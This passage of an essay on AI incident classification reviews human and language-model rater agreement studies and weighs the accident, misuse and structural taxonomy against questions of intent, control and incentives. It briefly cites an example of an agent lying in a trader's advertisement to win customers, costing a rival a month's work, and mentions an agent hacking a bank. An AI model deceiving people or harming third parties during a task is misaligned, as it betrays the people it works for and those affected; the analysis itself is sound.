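If two raters agree on 80 per cent of incidents and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

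*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports how well raters agreed on whether incidents matched a given topic. The average kappa between two humans was 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for AI chatbots. The average between a human and a language model was 0.69 for the vehicle injuries and 0.81 for chatbots. The researchers call this a sanity check because they had at most six pairs of human raters for each topic. One pairing of a human and the model agreed perfectly, which made the researchers suspect that the rater had access to the model's labels or the model had access to the rater's.

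In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, three of the authors labelled five incidents, with agreement between 0.65 and 0.78. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was lower, at about 0.55. The two studies therefore differ on whether a language model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, though they used different models and tasks. Strangers to the taxonomy would probably agree less than these coders did, because people who helped write a taxonomy should find it easier to apply.

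Slattery and colleagues' codes have less evidence behind them. One person coded each risk, discussing it with the team when necessary, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that agreement between its language model and the expert consensus is about as high as agreement between two experts, but the study behind this claim has not yet been published.

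None of this work tested the split into accidents, misuse and structural risks. It is much easier to tell whether an incident involves a self-driving car than whether somebody meant to cause harm. If raters reach only moderate agreement on the first kind of question, they would probably agree less on the second, especially when the user was reckless. A fair test would give outsiders the five versions of the boiler repairer's advertisement and ask them which ones are misuse.

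### Three boxes or separate questions

The best argument for keeping the three-way split is that it is easy to remember and separates risks that need different remedies. Refusal training, for example, can stop a malicious user but not a race between companies. Someone who hears only about misuse may never think of the other two kinds of risk, as Steven Byrnes found when he talked to newcomers.

Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme is further evidence for the accident, misuse and structural taxonomy. They looked for sources of risk that "warrant intervention", and their list still includes an intentional, a structural and an accidental cause. Their only real addition is a separate category for risks that arise within AI systems themselves.

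The argument for replacing the boxes is that the remedies don't stay inside them. Hendrycks and colleagues would make developers legally liable in order to reduce malicious use, which is a way of changing incentives. Refusal training is both a safeguard against misuse and something that can malfunction. An analyst could drop the labels and ask three questions about any harm:

- **Intent:** What did the user, the developer and anyone else involved want, expect or ignore?
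- **Control:** Who could have prevented the harm, and how much of it would remain if only they had acted differently?
- **Incentives:** Who gains if the harm continues, and who pays for it?

These questions are more useful in the case of the trader who let an agent win customers for him and did not want to know how. He suspected the agent might lie, but did not want it to. He could have read the advertisement before it appeared, and the developer could have made the agent ask him first. He gained customers, while the rival lost a month's work. We can reach these conclusions without deciding whether the lie was misuse or an accident, and each suggests a way to address the harm.

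They also distinguish cases that Slattery and colleagues code identically. The person who orders a bank robbery controls the whole crime, a single reviewer controls almost none of the total harm, and the maker of the nudify app controls every picture the app makes and profits from them.

The drawback is that the answers take work to find. Slattery and colleagues could not establish the intent behind 30 per cent of the risks they coded, even though they were working from descriptions by people who had set out to explain those risks. A short news report about an agent that has hacked a bank may not mention what the user typed, let alone what he expected or what the developer's tests had shown. A regulator with a hundred such reports can label most of them as misuse or accidents in a few hours. Answering the three questions properly could take weeks for each report, so it makes sense to reserve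 them for cases where the label would decide who has to pay or who has to change the product.
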